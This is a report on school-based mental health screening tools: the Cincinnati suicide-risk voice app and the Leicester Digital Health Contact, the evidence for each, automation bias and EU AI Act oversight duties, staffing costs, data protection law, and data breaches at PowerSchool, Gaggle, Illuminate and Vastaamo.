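Teachers can run the session with a script and some training. They need to see which pupils are present, whose device has frozen and who looks upset, but they don't need to see the answers. Pupils who feel some pressure from having a teacher in the room will probably answer more freely if the teacher can't see their answers. Teachers take classes through the Digital Health Contact, a health questionnaire for secondary schools in and around Leicester, England, but school staff don't see the answers or the alerts unless nurses find a safeguarding risk, according to *Exploring the Potential of a School-Based Online Health and Wellbeing Screening Tool*.

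Most problems during a screening session are small. For example, a twelve-year-old may ask what "feeling down" means, and the teacher's explanation may steer her answer. More seriously, the Illinois State Board of Education expects certain questions to make some pupils cry or become agitated, so it wants the adults in the room to be trained to notice distress and a counsellor or psychologist to be available while pupils answer. When pupils answer aloud instead of on a form, thirty in one room can hear each other, so a school that wants honest answers about home needs separate rooms with an adult near each.

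### The Cincinnati app

In Cincinnati, a clinician was in the room with the pupil, and the app was meant to help the clinician judge how much danger the pupil was in. Pestian's team at Cincinnati Children's Hospital had developed the software from more than 1,300 suicide notes and interviews with suicidal teenagers. IEEE Spectrum reported that the team had agreed with school psychologists on what to do when the app flagged a pupil, such as contacting parents or a crisis line.

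The hospital ran the first school study in 2016-17, and Clarigent Health, a start-up that took over the technology, ran another in 2019-20, according to the Cincinnati Enquirer's *Cincinnati schools are using an app to identify suicidal kids*. Schools got the app free if they enrolled pupils, with the pupils' and parents' consent. Craig Hockenberry, then superintendent of a district that had lost a pupil to suicide, said "it didn't matter what the program was" when he was looking for help.

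Ben Crotte, a therapist at one of the schools in the 2016 study, recorded talks with 15 to 20 pupils. He didn't see the app's results at the time, but Pestian later told him that it had rated two pupils as high risk. Crotte already knew about both and hadn't recommended hospital for either. He wonders whether seeing a result during the session would have made him feel "more pressured" to do so, although he thought hospital was clinically unnecessary. The app may have been right about both pupils, but showing him its results during the sessions could still have led to a worse decision.

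*A Feasibility Study Using a Machine Learning Suicide Risk Prediction Model* (Cohen, Wright-Berryman and colleagues, 2020) is the main published evidence from the schools. Between April and August 2019, ten therapists in eight schools recorded 267 sessions with 60 pupils. The therapists asked about hope, secrets, anger, fear and emotional pain, and the models analysed only the words of the replies. The best model distinguished sessions in which a pupil reported suicidal thoughts or self-harm from the rest with an AUC of 0.78, where 0.5 is chance.

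That's a respectable figure, but it is weak support for using the app in schools:

- All 60 pupils were already in therapy, and 46 had an anxiety disorder. The study can't show how the app would do with a whole year group.
- As in Guangdong, the researchers judged the model against a form that the pupil filled in at the same session, so a therapist who had read the form didn't need the prediction.
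- Many recordings came from the same pupils. One therapist's nine pupils produced 36 of the 70 sessions with reported risk, so the result is less certain than 267 sessions would suggest.
- The therapists rated each pupil's risk on a slider, but they found it confusing, and the researchers didn't use it to judge the model. The study therefore never tested whether the app knew anything the therapist didn't.

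Models whose training data included people with mental illness who weren't suicidal did worse, with an AUC of about 0.72. But a school therapist mostly sees pupils with mental health problems and needs to know which of them are in danger. *Virtually screening adults for depression, anxiety, and suicide risk using machine learning* (Wright-Berryman, Cohen and colleagues, 2023), a later study with authors from the company, had 1,433 participants, all adults.

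By then the app had been renamed Clairity, and Best Point, a local charity, had made it a standard screening tool for children aged 12 and over in around 80 schools. Debbie Gingrich, Best Point's chief program officer and a co-author of the 2019 study, told the Cincinnati Enquirer that Clairity had identified children whom staff would not have expected to be at risk, but she didn't reply when the newspaper asked how many. None of the school districts had data on whether the app worked, and most said the results were private to the clinician and the family. A district could have withheld names to protect privacy and still counted flags and outcomes.

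The county's juvenile court paid $20,000 for a year of the app and used it with 222 young people. The app rated a third of them at medium or high risk. Staff struggled with poor wifi and error messages, and some of the young people didn't understand the question "Do you have emotional pain?" The company advised giving a questionnaire about suicide to anyone with a raised rating. Deanna Nadermann, who directs the court's behavioural health services, asked, "Why don't I just do that assessment at the beginning?" The court didn't record outcomes either, and it ended the contract after two years.

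Others doubted that the app was fair. Of the four Clairity studies that reported participants' race, three had samples that were at least 74% white. Sunny Rai, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, had found that white people with depression used "I" more on social media, while Black people with depression didn't. Clarigent's chief executive said the algorithm wasn't biased but didn't provide the study that he said proved it. Jordan DeVylder, a social work researcher, worried instead about a powerful tool. He asked whether it would be ethical to force treatment on someone who had never mentioned suicide because an algorithm had flagged them.

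The reporter, a 25-year-old whose first language is Korean, also paid $180 for an assessment. The therapist who gave her the result by phone didn't at first understand why she was calling, then told her that the software had detected anxiety. The company later said it had detected nothing. One case isn't enough to establish how often this happened, but it is a clear failure to check a result before sharing it.

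The Cincinnati Enquirer's *AI startup featured in Enquirer investigation vacates office, shuts down website* (2025) reports that Clarigent's office was empty and its website offline in early 2025, two months after the investigation. The reporter's account for the Center for Health Journalism, *Cincinnati leaned hard into a youth mental health app, with sobering results*, draws on records from 65 school districts. No school that used the app could show that it had helped prevent a suicide. Suicides are so rare that few schools could show this for any programme, so a fairer test would have been whether therapists with the app found more pupils in need than therapists without it.

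### The Digital Health Contact

The Digital Health Contact uses fixed rules instead of a trained model. Pupils answer 30 questions on subjects such as mood, self-harm, body image, diet, drugs and sexual health, and can add comments. Certain answers or words raise a "red flag", which goes to public health nurses employed by the local health service. Woodrow, Fairbrother and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the potential of a school-based online health and wellbeing screening tool*, describe what happens next:

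1. A nurse goes through the referrals. She takes off the list any pupil who doesn't seem to need help or whom a specialist service is already seeing.
2. She offers the others a first assessment at school within two weeks, starting with the most urgent, such as pupils who report self-harm. It usually takes 20 minutes.
3. Depending on what she finds, she gives advice, refers the pupil urgently to a specialist, or carries out a full health assessment, which takes about an hour.
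4. If the pupil needs more help, a nurse or health worker provides it, usually over four sessions.

A pupil can decline the first assessment, and school pastoral staff then follow up. The nurse can find out why the software flagged a pupil, because it responds to particular answers and words. If a boy writes that his brother will kill him for losing a bike, she can read the sentence and dismiss the flag. A therapist with a voice model's score has nothing comparable to read. The health service wrote the questions itself instead of using a validated scale, so it's hard to know how many troubled pupils they miss.

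The 14 nurses, managers and school leaders whom Woodrow and colleagues interviewed liked the programme, and one nurse said she would gladly see 200 children to find one who needed help. But people who disliked it may not have volunteered for an interview. *The impact of the newly developed school-based 'Digital Health Contact'* (Porter, d'Apice and colleagues, 2024) compared 22 schools that used the programme with 14 that didn't. After adjusting for differences between the schools, it found that similar numbers of pupils were referred to nurses. But it counted only the usual referrals by teachers and pupils themselves, because nobody could supply the number that came from the questionnaire, so it can't show how many extra pupils the questionnaire identified.

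In one school, 164 pupils answered the questionnaire in Year 9 and again two years later. The first time, 79 of them (48%) had at least one red flag, and 24 of those saw a nurse. By the second questionnaire, red flags had not fallen significantly more among the pupils who saw a nurse than among the others. With only 24 such pupils, the study could easily have missed a real benefit.

The nurses' check is much better organised than the process in Cincinnati, where staff relied on a score and their own instincts. It is still unclear whether the check makes pupils healthier.

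### Do people correct a score or follow it?

Crotte's worry about feeling pressured concerns automation bias, which means relying on a machine's output when one's own judgement would have been better. Most experiments on this bias come from medicine.

In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read mammograms with suggestions that appeared to come from an AI. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. In the same year, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 hospital clinicians on written cases. Their accuracy was 73% without help and fell by about 11 percentage points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model. Showing them which part of each patient's X-ray the model had relied on barely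 helped.

Training may not stop people from relying on wrong AI advice. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave written cases to doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in AI. Those whose chatbot gave some wrong advice scored about 14 percentage points lower than those whose chatbot didn't.

People can also catch the errors. A child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used software that gave each family a risk score, and a technical fault made some scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, even when they needed a supervisor's permission to overrule the software. The staff had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, which probably explains much of the difference.

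People sometimes ignore the score. In a trial by Colin Walsh and colleagues (2025) in neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, software estimated patients' suicide risk and prompted doctors to ask about it. Doctors decided to ask in 42% of visits when a pop-up interrupted them, but in only 4% when the information was shown in the patient's chart.

None of these people were school counsellors, but the results suggest that a counsellor needs more than a score. A counsellor who has talked to the pupil and can see his answers and attendance is in much the same position as the hotline staff, while one who sees only "at risk: 0.83" is closer to the inexperienced radiologists. She could also listen to the recordings. In the Guangdong anxiety test, a pupil's speech lasted little more than a minute, so listening to the roughly 178 pupils whom the model would flag in a school of 1,000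 would take about three and a half hours. It would help most if she wrote down her own view of each pupil before seeing the score, so that the school could compare the two.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act turns this kind of checking into a legal duty for high-risk systems. Under Article 14, suppliers must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, those people must be able to:

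- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it isn't working properly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or overrule its output
- stop it

Article 26 puts a matching duty on users of the system, including schools. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. A class teacher who can't cancel a flag wouldn't qualify, and a counsellor with no time to review the flags arguably wouldn't either.

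Like the other high-risk duties, these start only in December 2027 for voice tools that the ban does not cover, and they may never apply to a tool that uses only transcripts.

European data protection law restricts decisions made by software alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself be such a decision if others rely on it heavily. The same reasoning might apply to a school that referred every flagged pupil without further review, if a court accepted that a referral affects the pupil seriously enough.

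Article 14 requires that people be able to overrule a score. A simple test of whether they use that power is to count how often they do. Most of the Guangdong model's anxiety flags were false alarms, so a counsellor who used it for a whole term without overruling any would probably not be checking them. Sumiya and colleagues also ask whether a system has a way to correct mistaken assessments. When a counsellor overrules a flag, that decision has to replace it in the pupil's file. Otherwise the pupil's next school will see the mistaken flag.

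### Acting on the result in Illinois

The Illinois State Board of Education advises schools to tell crisis teams and local mental health services the screening dates in advance, and to decide beforehand where they will refer pupils. Someone with suitable credentials should score the answers, and staff should review them, ideally on the same day, especially for pupils at high risk. If a questionnaire asks about self-harm, schools should avoid collecting it on a Friday afternoon and leaving the answers unread until Monday.

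The school should contact parents about a worrying result by phone or in person, through someone trained to have that conversation. The board wants staff to describe what they have seen and what could happen next, without naming a condition. A counsellor might say, "Your daughter told us she's sleeping badly and feels down most days, and we'd like to talk about what might help," rather than that the girl has tested positive for depression. Counselling or a referral needs separate consent.

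Screening can also trigger the duty Gorman cites to look for and evaluate pupils who may have a disability. This duty, known as Child Find, comes from the Individuals with Disabilities Education Act, the federal law on special education. Once a school has a worrying screening result on record, it will find it harder to claim that it had no reason to suspect a disability. The board warns that a district with no procedure for reviewing results may break the law. But a score alone doesn't justify a special education referral, so staff should also consider the pupil's grades and behaviour and what the school has already tried.

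A flag doesn't oblige the district to pay for whatever treatment someone recommends, although a pupil who qualifies under disability law may be entitled to some services. State law generally protects districts from claims over ordinary scoring mistakes, but it may not protect staff who ignore clear signs that a pupil is in crisis.

The board's advice on who sees the results is less consistent. Its privacy section limits access to staff who need the results, but its sample list of duties has principals "share results with staff", and its checklist has schools give results to teachers. Unless the results in those two passages are schoolwide totals, districts would do better to follow the privacy section. For example, a maths teacher may need to know that a pupil will miss a lesson, but not the pupil's screening score.

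### The hours and the people to do them

At the rates in the SHIELD trial, a questionnaire would flag 159 pupils in a school of 1,000, and the school's team would confirm that 36 of them needed further help. In this workload estimate, the appointment lengths come from the Leicester nurses' figures, but the time for notes and a phone call home, and the 45 minutes for each later session, are assumptions.

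| Step | Pupils | Time for each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| First conversation | 159 | 20 minutes | 53 |
| Notes and a call home | 159 | 20 minutes | 53 |
| Full assessment | 36 | 1 hour | 36 |
| Four sessions of help | 36 | 3 hours | 108 |
| Total | | | 250 |

That is 15 minutes for every pupil in the school, flagged or not. The estimate excludes time spent on crises, missed appointments and families who don't answer the phone. If the Guangdong anxiety model flagged pupils instead of the questionnaire, the first two steps would take about 119 hours rather than 106, and screening for depression would add to that. Staff would have to complete 53 hours of first conversations within the Leicester programme's two-week limit.

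In the United States, there was one school counsellor for every 371 pupils in 2024-25, against a recommended 250, according to the American School Counselor Association's *ASCA Releases Updated Student-to-School-Counselor Ratio Data* (2026). Spending 15 minutes on each pupil would take a counsellor about 93 hours. In elementary and middle schools, where each counsellor has between 571 and 694 pupils, it would take 143 to 174 hours. School counsellors also help with timetables and college applications, and not all of them can assess a suicidal child. There are even fewer school psychologists, about one for every 1,065 pupils, according to *Training Comprehensive School Mental Health Providers*.

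The Illinois State Board of Education's *School Screening Readiness Report* (2025) found that about 71% of districts already did some kind of wellness screening, and listed a lack of qualified staff among the obstacles to screening everyone. In England, mental health support teams from outside the school now work in almost 11,800 schools and colleges, according to the Department for Education's *Record numbers of children with mental health support in schools* (2026).

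China requires every school to have at least one full-time mental health specialist, and some regions aim for one per 1,000 pupils, according to *Challenges and prospects of integrating mental health education in Chinese schools*. A new national standard of May 2026 repeats the requirement and gives schools three years to comply, according to China Policy's *PRC upgrades school baseline, adds mental health and safety rules*. Every school in Tianhe had such a teacher, but Tianhe is in the middle of a rich city. Suining, a county in Jiangsu province, had 79 full-time mental health teachers for about 140,000 pupils, and only about 35% of its schools had a full-time post, according to *Pseudo-professional mechanism of collaborative mental health support in low-resource county-level contexts*. That is roughly 1,770 pupils per full-time teacher, and each teacher would need about 440 hours to follow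 up one round of screening. Another 285 teachers had relevant certificates and mostly did this work part-time.

Teachers may not refer pupils to mental health staff even when their school has them. In *Beyond Problem-Solving*, a study of Chinese homeroom teachers, who look after one class throughout the day, none of the participants reported referring a pupil to these staff. Outside school, China had 6.6 psychiatrists per 100,000 people in 2025 and is aiming for eight by 2030, according to Xinhua's *China aims for 110,000 psychiatrists by 2030* (2026).

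Some Chinese schools have trained pupils to look out for one another. Xinhua's *China fosters caring support networks to protect children's mental health* (2026) describes a programme with UNICEF in which 3,730 peer supporters at 58 schools helped to refer 306 pupils for further help. A pupil who notices a classmate sitting alone can help in ways that software can't, but nobody should expect pupils to assess the flags that screening software raises.

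If a school has too few staff to follow up every flag, screening one class of 30 a week would be more honest than raising the cut-off, which reduces the workload by missing some troubled pupils. On the figures above, one class a week would mean about seven and a half hours of follow-up a week for most of the school year, and a counsellor who fell behind could postpone the next class.

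## Who holds and sees the recordings and scores

A counsellor who follows up a flag needs the pupil's score and the answers behind it. She may also want to hear the recording, but by then a company usually holds it and the transcript. Different people need the score, the answers, the recording and the transcript, so a school that treats them all as "the result" will give people data they don't need.

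### From the pupil's device to the clinic

The recording is the largest item and the one that the fewest people need. The app keeps a copy on the device until the upload finishes, so a failed upload on a shared laptop could leave one pupil's recording accessible to the next. Software on the company's server needs the file for a few minutes. After that, a school's only good reason to want the recording is that the counsellor may listen to it before acting on a flag.

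A transcript is easier to misuse than a recording because a thief can search 1,000 transcripts for a surname in a second, without having to listen to anything. If the app sends speech to another company for transcription, that company may also have a copy. Pupils also talk about siblings and classmates, who haven't consented.

Each questionnaire has seven or nine answers, and the last one on the PHQ-9 shows whether a pupil has had thoughts of death or self-harm. The counsellor should see every answer, not just the total, because a score of 12 from symptoms such as tiredness and poor sleep calls for a different conversation from one that includes thoughts of self-harm.

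The score, or the flag based on it, is the smallest piece of data and reaches the most people. The school office, the education authority, the parents, a clinic and the pupil's next school may all receive it.

Laws rarely settle the details. Sumiya and colleagues drew up 52 questions for Japanese schools, including who should store the information, where and for how long, but they name no key law for that question. The table shows a cautious arrangement. Its storage periods are suggestions, and local rules on school records may require longer ones.

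| Handover | Who decides | Who may look | How long to keep it | How it disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device to company: recording, answers | School, in its contract | Nobody on the device | Until the server confirms the upload | The app deletes the local copy |
| On the company's server: recording, transcript | School | Software; an engineer only when the school asks for a repair | 30 days, so that the counsellor can listen | The company deletes every copy, including its subcontractors', and confirms it in writing |
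| Company to school: answers, score | School | Counsellor and one deputy | To the end of the next school year | The school deletes the answers and score but keeps the counsellor's short note |
| School to education authority | The authority, within the law | Officials, who see totals only | As long as the totals are useful | No data on individual pupils to delete |
| School to guardian | The law, with a say for older pupils | Guardian | The family's choice | Outside the school's control |
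| School to clinic: score, answers | Guardian or pupil | The people treating the pupil | The clinic's own rules, often many years | Outside the school's control |

Backups make recordings harder to delete, because a company that removes a file from its main server may still have a copy elsewhere. One solution is to encrypt each school's recordings with a separate key and destroy the key on the deletion date, so that nobody can read the copies left in backups.

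An education authority seldom needs pupils' names. The Illinois State Board of Education's *Universal Mental Health Screening Public Act 104-0032 Frequently Asked Questions* confirms that the state's screening law doesn't require schools to share the data with anyone outside the school. Guangzhou, by contrast, holds the results of the whole city's children on one platform. Totals also need some care, because if a report shows that one of the eleven girls in a small school's ninth grade was flagged, her classmates may guess who it was.

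### Controllers and processors

Under European data protection law, a school that buys a screening tool is normally the controller, because it decides why and how to use the data. The company is the processor, which handles the data on the school's behalf. They need a contract that requires the company to act only on the school's documented instructions, keep the data secure, get permission before bringing in subcontractors, allow audits, and delete or return the data when the service ends.

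A processor may choose technical details such as the brand of server. The controller has to decide which data to collect and from whom, who sees it, and how long to keep it. Many schools leave these choices to the company's standard terms. This blurs the two roles, because a company that sets its own retention period is making a controller's decision.

If the company keeps the recordings for research, such as training its next model, it is a controller for that use under the GDPR, because the company chose the use and the school didn't need it for screening. The company then needs its own legal ground, must tell families itself, and is responsible for what goes wrong. The school also needs a legal ground for sharing the recordings. If the school or a university helps to design the research, it may be a joint controller with the company, and they must then agree who does what.

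By this test, the company behind the Guangdong dataset would have been a controller if it had done the same work in Europe, because most of the researchers were affiliated with it and they decided what to train. Chinese law makes a similar distinction, and a company that handles data for someone else may use it only for the agreed purpose.

American law doesn't use these terms for school records, but the same dispute arises in the United States. According to the privacy campaigner Haimson (2026, *In which NYC Department of Education proves once again it has little*), PowerSchool, a large supplier of school software, recently agreed to pay $17.25 million to settle claims that its Naviance platform had passed pupils' sensitive data to third parties for marketing.

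### Parents and school records in the United States

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) covers schools that receive money from the federal Department of Education. It lets parents see their child's education records and, with many exceptions, forbids schools to release them without a parent's written consent. The Congressional Research Service's *The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA)* (2026) explains that an education record is anything that directly relates to a student and is maintained by a school or someone acting for it. A PHQ-9 score in a counselling file and a recording that a company stores for the school both fit this definition.

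The word "maintains" leaves a little room for argument. In 2002 the Supreme Court ruled that papers pupils mark for each other aren't education records before the teacher has collected them and written down the grades. A company could argue the same for a recording that its software analyses and deletes within minutes, but not credibly for one it keeps for a month.

FERPA doesn't cover a counsellor's private notes if she shows them to nobody except a substitute. Once she types them into a system that colleagues can open, parents can ask to read them.

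A school must let parents see a record within 45 days of a request. They can also challenge its content and have a hearing, so they could at least ask the school to correct a flag that the counsellor has overruled. These rights pass to the pupil at 18. In Europe the equivalent rights belong to the child from the start, and a pupil who is mature enough can use them herself.

Putting the scores in a separate folder doesn't keep them from parents. In March 2025 the department wrote to schools about the "gender plans" that some kept apart from pupils' official files. It said that parents may inspect everything the school maintains about their child, with a few statutory exceptions. In January 2026 it found California's education department in breach over such plans, and in February California told its schools that parents could see them. The department has objected on similar grounds to Illinois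 letting schools keep screening results out of a pupil's official record.

Illinois schools face a harder problem because the state's confidentiality law can conflict with FERPA. Where the state law applies, a pupil aged 12 to 17 can object to disclosure, and a therapist can refuse to show parents the record for compelling reasons. The parents may then ask a court to decide. The Illinois State Board of Education tells districts that the stricter confidentiality rule applies when a record falls under both laws. But if a 14-year-old objected to her father's FERPA request for her answers, the school would have to choose between the state law and FERPA, which gives him access within 45 days. A district should ask its lawyer about this before the first screening.

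The Illinois board doesn't regard screening results as part of a pupil's permanent record. It suggests that districts consider holding them as temporary records, with a procedure for destroying them. It also wants districts to tell parents in the notice how long they will keep the results. FERPA sets no general deletion date, so without a local rule a score can stay on file indefinitely.

### When a company counts as a school official

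Schools may share records without consent with "school officials" who have a legitimate educational interest in them. A teacher can be one, and so can an outside company if it meets four conditions:

- The school has determined that the company has a legitimate educational interest in the records.
- The company does a job that the school would otherwise give to its own employees.
- The school directly controls how the company keeps and uses the records.
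- The company uses the records only for the purpose for which it received them and doesn't pass them on without permission.

The department accepts a contract as evidence of direct control, and in some cases it accepts the company's own terms of service. A principal who clicks "accept" may therefore meet the condition on paper even if nobody at the school has read the terms. The limit on reuse is stronger and generally prevents a company from selling the records or using them for other purposes.

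Companies may share data without consent once they have removed everything that could identify a pupil, either on its own or combined with other information that people could reasonably obtain. The department's guidance applies the same rule to by-products such as the time a pupil takes over a task. A table of response times can probably meet this standard, but a recording is much harder to anonymise because anyone who knows the pupil can recognise their voice.

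In an emergency, FERPA lets a school share a record with anyone who needs it to protect a pupil or someone else. The school must be able to describe a significant threat, and must write down what the threat was and whom it told. A pupil's answer that she plans to hurt herself tonight would clearly qualify, but a voice model's score of 0.83 is weak support on its own. FERPA covers only records, so a teacher who overhears a threat in the corridor can report it straight away.

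### Where health privacy law takes over

HIPAA, the American health privacy law, usually doesn't protect a depression score that a school holds as an education record, though many parents assume it does. HIPAA may apply when an outside health provider covered by the law sees the pupil and keeps its own records, as typically happens when a school brings in a telehealth service. The same PHQ-9 result can then be covered by FERPA in the counsellor's file and by HIPAA at the clinic.

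A company that sells a screening app to schools doesn't fall under HIPAA just because the app is about health. Parents should ask which law covers each copy of the recordings and scores, because a regulator can fine providers under HIPAA, while the remedy under FERPA is for the Department of Education to cut a school's funding. The Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that families can't sue a school under FERPA, so they have to rely on other laws, as the families in the PowerSchool case are doing.

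### Health data and the impact assessment in Europe

The GDPR gives health data extra protection wherever it is held, so a score keeps that protection when it moves from a clinic to a school. The school needs an additional legal justification for handling health data, and its security has to match the harm a leak could do. After a breach, it normally has 72 hours to tell the regulator, and it must also tell the pupils or their families if the risk to them is high.

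Before screening starts, the school must also do a data protection impact assessment, which Chelmer Valley High School failed to do. The GDPR requires one for handling health data on a large scale, and screening a whole school has other features that regulators treat as warning signs: it involves children, software scores them, and the technology is new. China's data protection law also requires an assessment before anyone handles sensitive data, and the handler must keep the report for at least three years.

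The GDPR asks for four things. For a voice screening, they could look like this:

- *What will happen to the data.* The school traces the four items and lists every company that touches them, including the speech recogniser and the cloud host, with the countries involved and the deletion dates.
- *Whether it is necessary and proportionate.* The school has to explain why a questionnaire isn't enough. In the Guangdong anxiety test, the sound added very little to the words, and such a small gain is a poor reason to store a thousand children's voices.
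- *What could go wrong for pupils.* A leak belongs here, but so do a false flag, a classmate named in a transcript, a result sent home to a violent parent, and a teacher who reads an old score and expects less.
- *What the school will do about it.* Each risk needs a measure and the name of the person responsible. "Appropriate safeguards will apply" is no answer.

The school should ask pupils and parents for their views where appropriate. If a high risk remains, it has to consult the regulator before screening begins. It also needs to review the assessment when something changes, such as when the company replaces its model or moves its servers.

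Companies often supply a completed assessment with their product. The assessment can describe the software, but not conditions at the school, such as having one counsellor who works on Tuesdays or an office computer password that forty people share.

### PowerSchool

PowerSchool's student information system holds registration, attendance and health details for schools in many countries. In December 2024 an intruder logged in to the company's support portal with credentials stolen from a technical support subcontractor working outside the United States. The system required multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity besides the password. The portal gave access to the system but didn't require this second proof from PowerSchool's own users, according to the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Privacy Complaint Report* (2025). The intruder then ran a script that copied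 the student and educator tables from each customer's database.

The intruder could enter only the systems of customers that had given PowerSchool's support staff access. That access was off by default, and school boards could turn it on for chosen dates, but many had set it to "always on". PowerSchool told the commissioner that boards without the "always on" setting were not affected. Storing the data on a board's own server did not protect it, because the same support access reached it there.

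PowerSchool learned of the theft on 28 December, when it received the ransom demand. Someone had used the same credentials in August and September, but the company no longer had the logs that could have shown whether pupils' data was taken then. It told the boards on 7 January, although some of their contracts required notice within 24 hours. PowerSchool paid the ransom, but in May 2025 the Toronto and Peel boards received new extortion emails about the same data.

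The PowerSchool breach affected about 3.86 million people in Ontario and 5.2 million across Canada. The Record's *Texas sues PowerSchool for breach exposing the data of students and teachers* gives a total of 62.4 million students and 9.5 million teachers, from about 6,500 of the company's 18,000 customers. Some of the people affected had left school long ago, as Peel's records went back to 1965 and Toronto's to 1985. Several boards acknowledged that they had no further use for some of the data once a person had left.

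In Newfoundland and Labrador, where pupil records went back to 1995, the thief also took 244,917 health-plan numbers. The province's privacy commissioner found that the education department had no legal authority to collect or keep the numbers and recommended that it delete them (*Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner releases Report P-2026-001*, 2026).

Most of the Ontario boards had no regular way to check whether PowerSchool kept its promises. Many cited statements on its website that it held security certificates. PowerSchool posted its audit reports to an online account without notifying the boards, so they had to log in and look. The commissioner held that the boards remained accountable even when they outsourced. A small district can hardly audit a multinational company, though. The Ontario and Alberta commissioners asked their governments to help with joint bargaining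 and technical advice (Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta, *Ontario and Alberta privacy commissioners release investigation findings into PowerSchool breach*, 2025).

In October 2025 a US judge sentenced Matthew Lane, a 20-year-old former student, to four years in prison for this and another extortion, and ordered him to pay about $14.1 million in restitution (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts' *Worcester College Student Sentenced to Four Years in Prison for Cyber Extortions* (2025)). The lawsuits against the company continue. In March 2026 a federal judge in California let most of the claims by users and school districts go ahead, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bain Struggles to Dismiss PowerSchool User Data Breach Claims* (2026). The case was still pending in November, when Haimson criticised New York City for extending a separate PowerSchool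 contract. The Texas Attorney General has also sued over the data of more than 800,000 Texans.

### Gaggle, Illuminate and Vastaamo

The PowerSchool tables included some medical details but held mostly administrative data. Three other cases involved data closer to what a screening collects.

Gaggle sells software that searches what pupils write on school accounts for signs of self-harm or violence and alerts the school. Reporters from the Seattle Times and the Associated Press asked the school district of Vancouver, Washington, for records about the software, and in March 2025 they reported that the district had sent them almost 3,500 unredacted pupil documents by mistake. Pupils had written about depression, suicide and trouble at home. Anyone with a link to a screenshot of their writing could open it without a password. Gaggle said this allowed staff who received an alert at night to read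 it quickly. After the reporters raised the problem, the company began requiring a login for links older than 72 hours, and the district apologised.

Illuminate Education makes software that schools use to track grades, attendance and behaviour. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a hacker entered its systems in December 2021 with the login of an employee who had left three and a half years earlier, and reached the data of 10.1 million students, including some health information. The FTC also alleged that Illuminate took nearly two years to tell some of the districts. In November 2025 the company agreed to pay $5.1 million to California, New York and Connecticut. The next month the FTC announced its own settlement, which requires Illuminate to delete data it doesn't need and publish a schedule for deleting the rest.

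Stolen mental health records can be used to extort patients and can't be made private again once published, as happened at Vastaamo, a Finnish chain of psychotherapy clinics. For more than a year, its patient database was reachable from the internet without proper protection. In 2020 an extortionist demanded about €450,000 in bitcoin. When Vastaamo didn't pay, he published patients' therapy notes and then wrote to patients asking for €200 each. Vastaamo had treated about 33,000 people, some of them children. The company went bankrupt in 2021, and the data protection authority fined it €608,000 that December. In April 2024 a district court sentenced Aleksanteri Kivimäki to six years and three months in prison in the case, and he appealed.

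### What would have limited the damage

Collecting less is the simplest protection, because data a school never collected can't be stolen from it. Newfoundland's health-plan numbers are the clearest example. In screening, the equivalent choice is whether to record voices at all. A school that uses only the PHQ-9 and deletes the answers after follow-up would lose much less in a breach than one that has let a company store pupils' accounts of their families. A clinic like Vastaamo has to keep notes, but it can store them separately from names and contact details.

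If the company stores recordings under codes and only the school holds the list of names, an extortionist with the company's files won't know whom to contact, though a voice or a surname in a transcript may still identify a pupil. Encryption does less when an intruder has a valid login, because the system decrypts the data as it would for the real user. To guard against this, the school has to hold the key and release it for one repair at a time. School boards using PowerSchool that hadn't left support access permanently open had similar protection. Illuminate could have limited its breach by keeping its backups separate from its live databases, as California's attorney general pointed out.

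Limiting access to a small group works only if its members are named. "Authorised staff" can mean two people or two hundred, while a list of names makes it clear whose access to remove when an employee leaves. Illuminate failed to remove one former employee's access. A login for each named person would also have made Gaggle's open links useless to outsiders, and the counsellor on call could still have read an alert at night. Preventing Vancouver's mistake would instead have required a second person to check the documents before they went out. With a voice tool, the school's list should also include the company's engineers.

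The sooner a school deletes recordings, the fewer people a breach can affect. A school of 1,000 that records every pupil once a year and deletes nothing has 10,000 recordings after ten years. If it instead screens one class of 30 a week and deletes each recording after 30 days, it never has more than about 150. If PowerSchool's Canadian customers had deleted old records, the PowerSchool breach would still have exposed the data of current pupils, but not that of people who had left school decades before.

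Schools have reasons to keep some record of a screening. A new counsellor may need to know that a pupil was in danger last year, and a district may have to show that it acted on a worrying result. A short note in the counsellor's own words meets both needs better than an old score. Schools can check whether the company deletes recordings on time by asking for one after its deletion date, such as a March recording in July. If the company still has it, recordings aren't being deleted on schedule.

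## Reusing pupils' recordings for research and model training

Companies and universities have reasons to keep pupils' recordings, and sometimes to publish them. Once the recordings are deleted, a company cannot use them to train its next model, and researchers who doubt the company's findings cannot use them to check. Pupils gain little from this reuse, and the permission given for their screening may not cover it.

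### When the purpose changes

Under the GDPR, an organisation may reuse data only for purposes compatible with the original one. Compatibility depends on how closely the two purposes are linked, how sensitive the data is and what the reuse could mean for the person. The regulation presumes that scientific research is compatible if the researchers protect the data, for instance by replacing names with codes. This presumption is much more useful to a university studying how depressed teenagers speak than to a company improving its product, although the regulation's introductory text does count privately funded research as scientific research.

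Health data needs an extra justification, which for research is usually explicit consent or an EU or national law that allows the study. If the school relied on consent for the screening, that consent covers only what the school asked about, so a guardian who agreed to a mood check hasn't agreed to the recording being used to train a model.

Chinese law is stricter as written. The Personal Information Protection Law requires new consent when the purpose changes, and separate consent both before a handler passes personal data to another handler and before it makes the data public. A guardian must give consent for a child under 14. Even if the yearly test needs no consent because it is a statutory duty, that exemption hardly covers publishing the answers. These requirements don't apply if the data is anonymised, meaning that it can't identify anyone and nobody can reverse the process.

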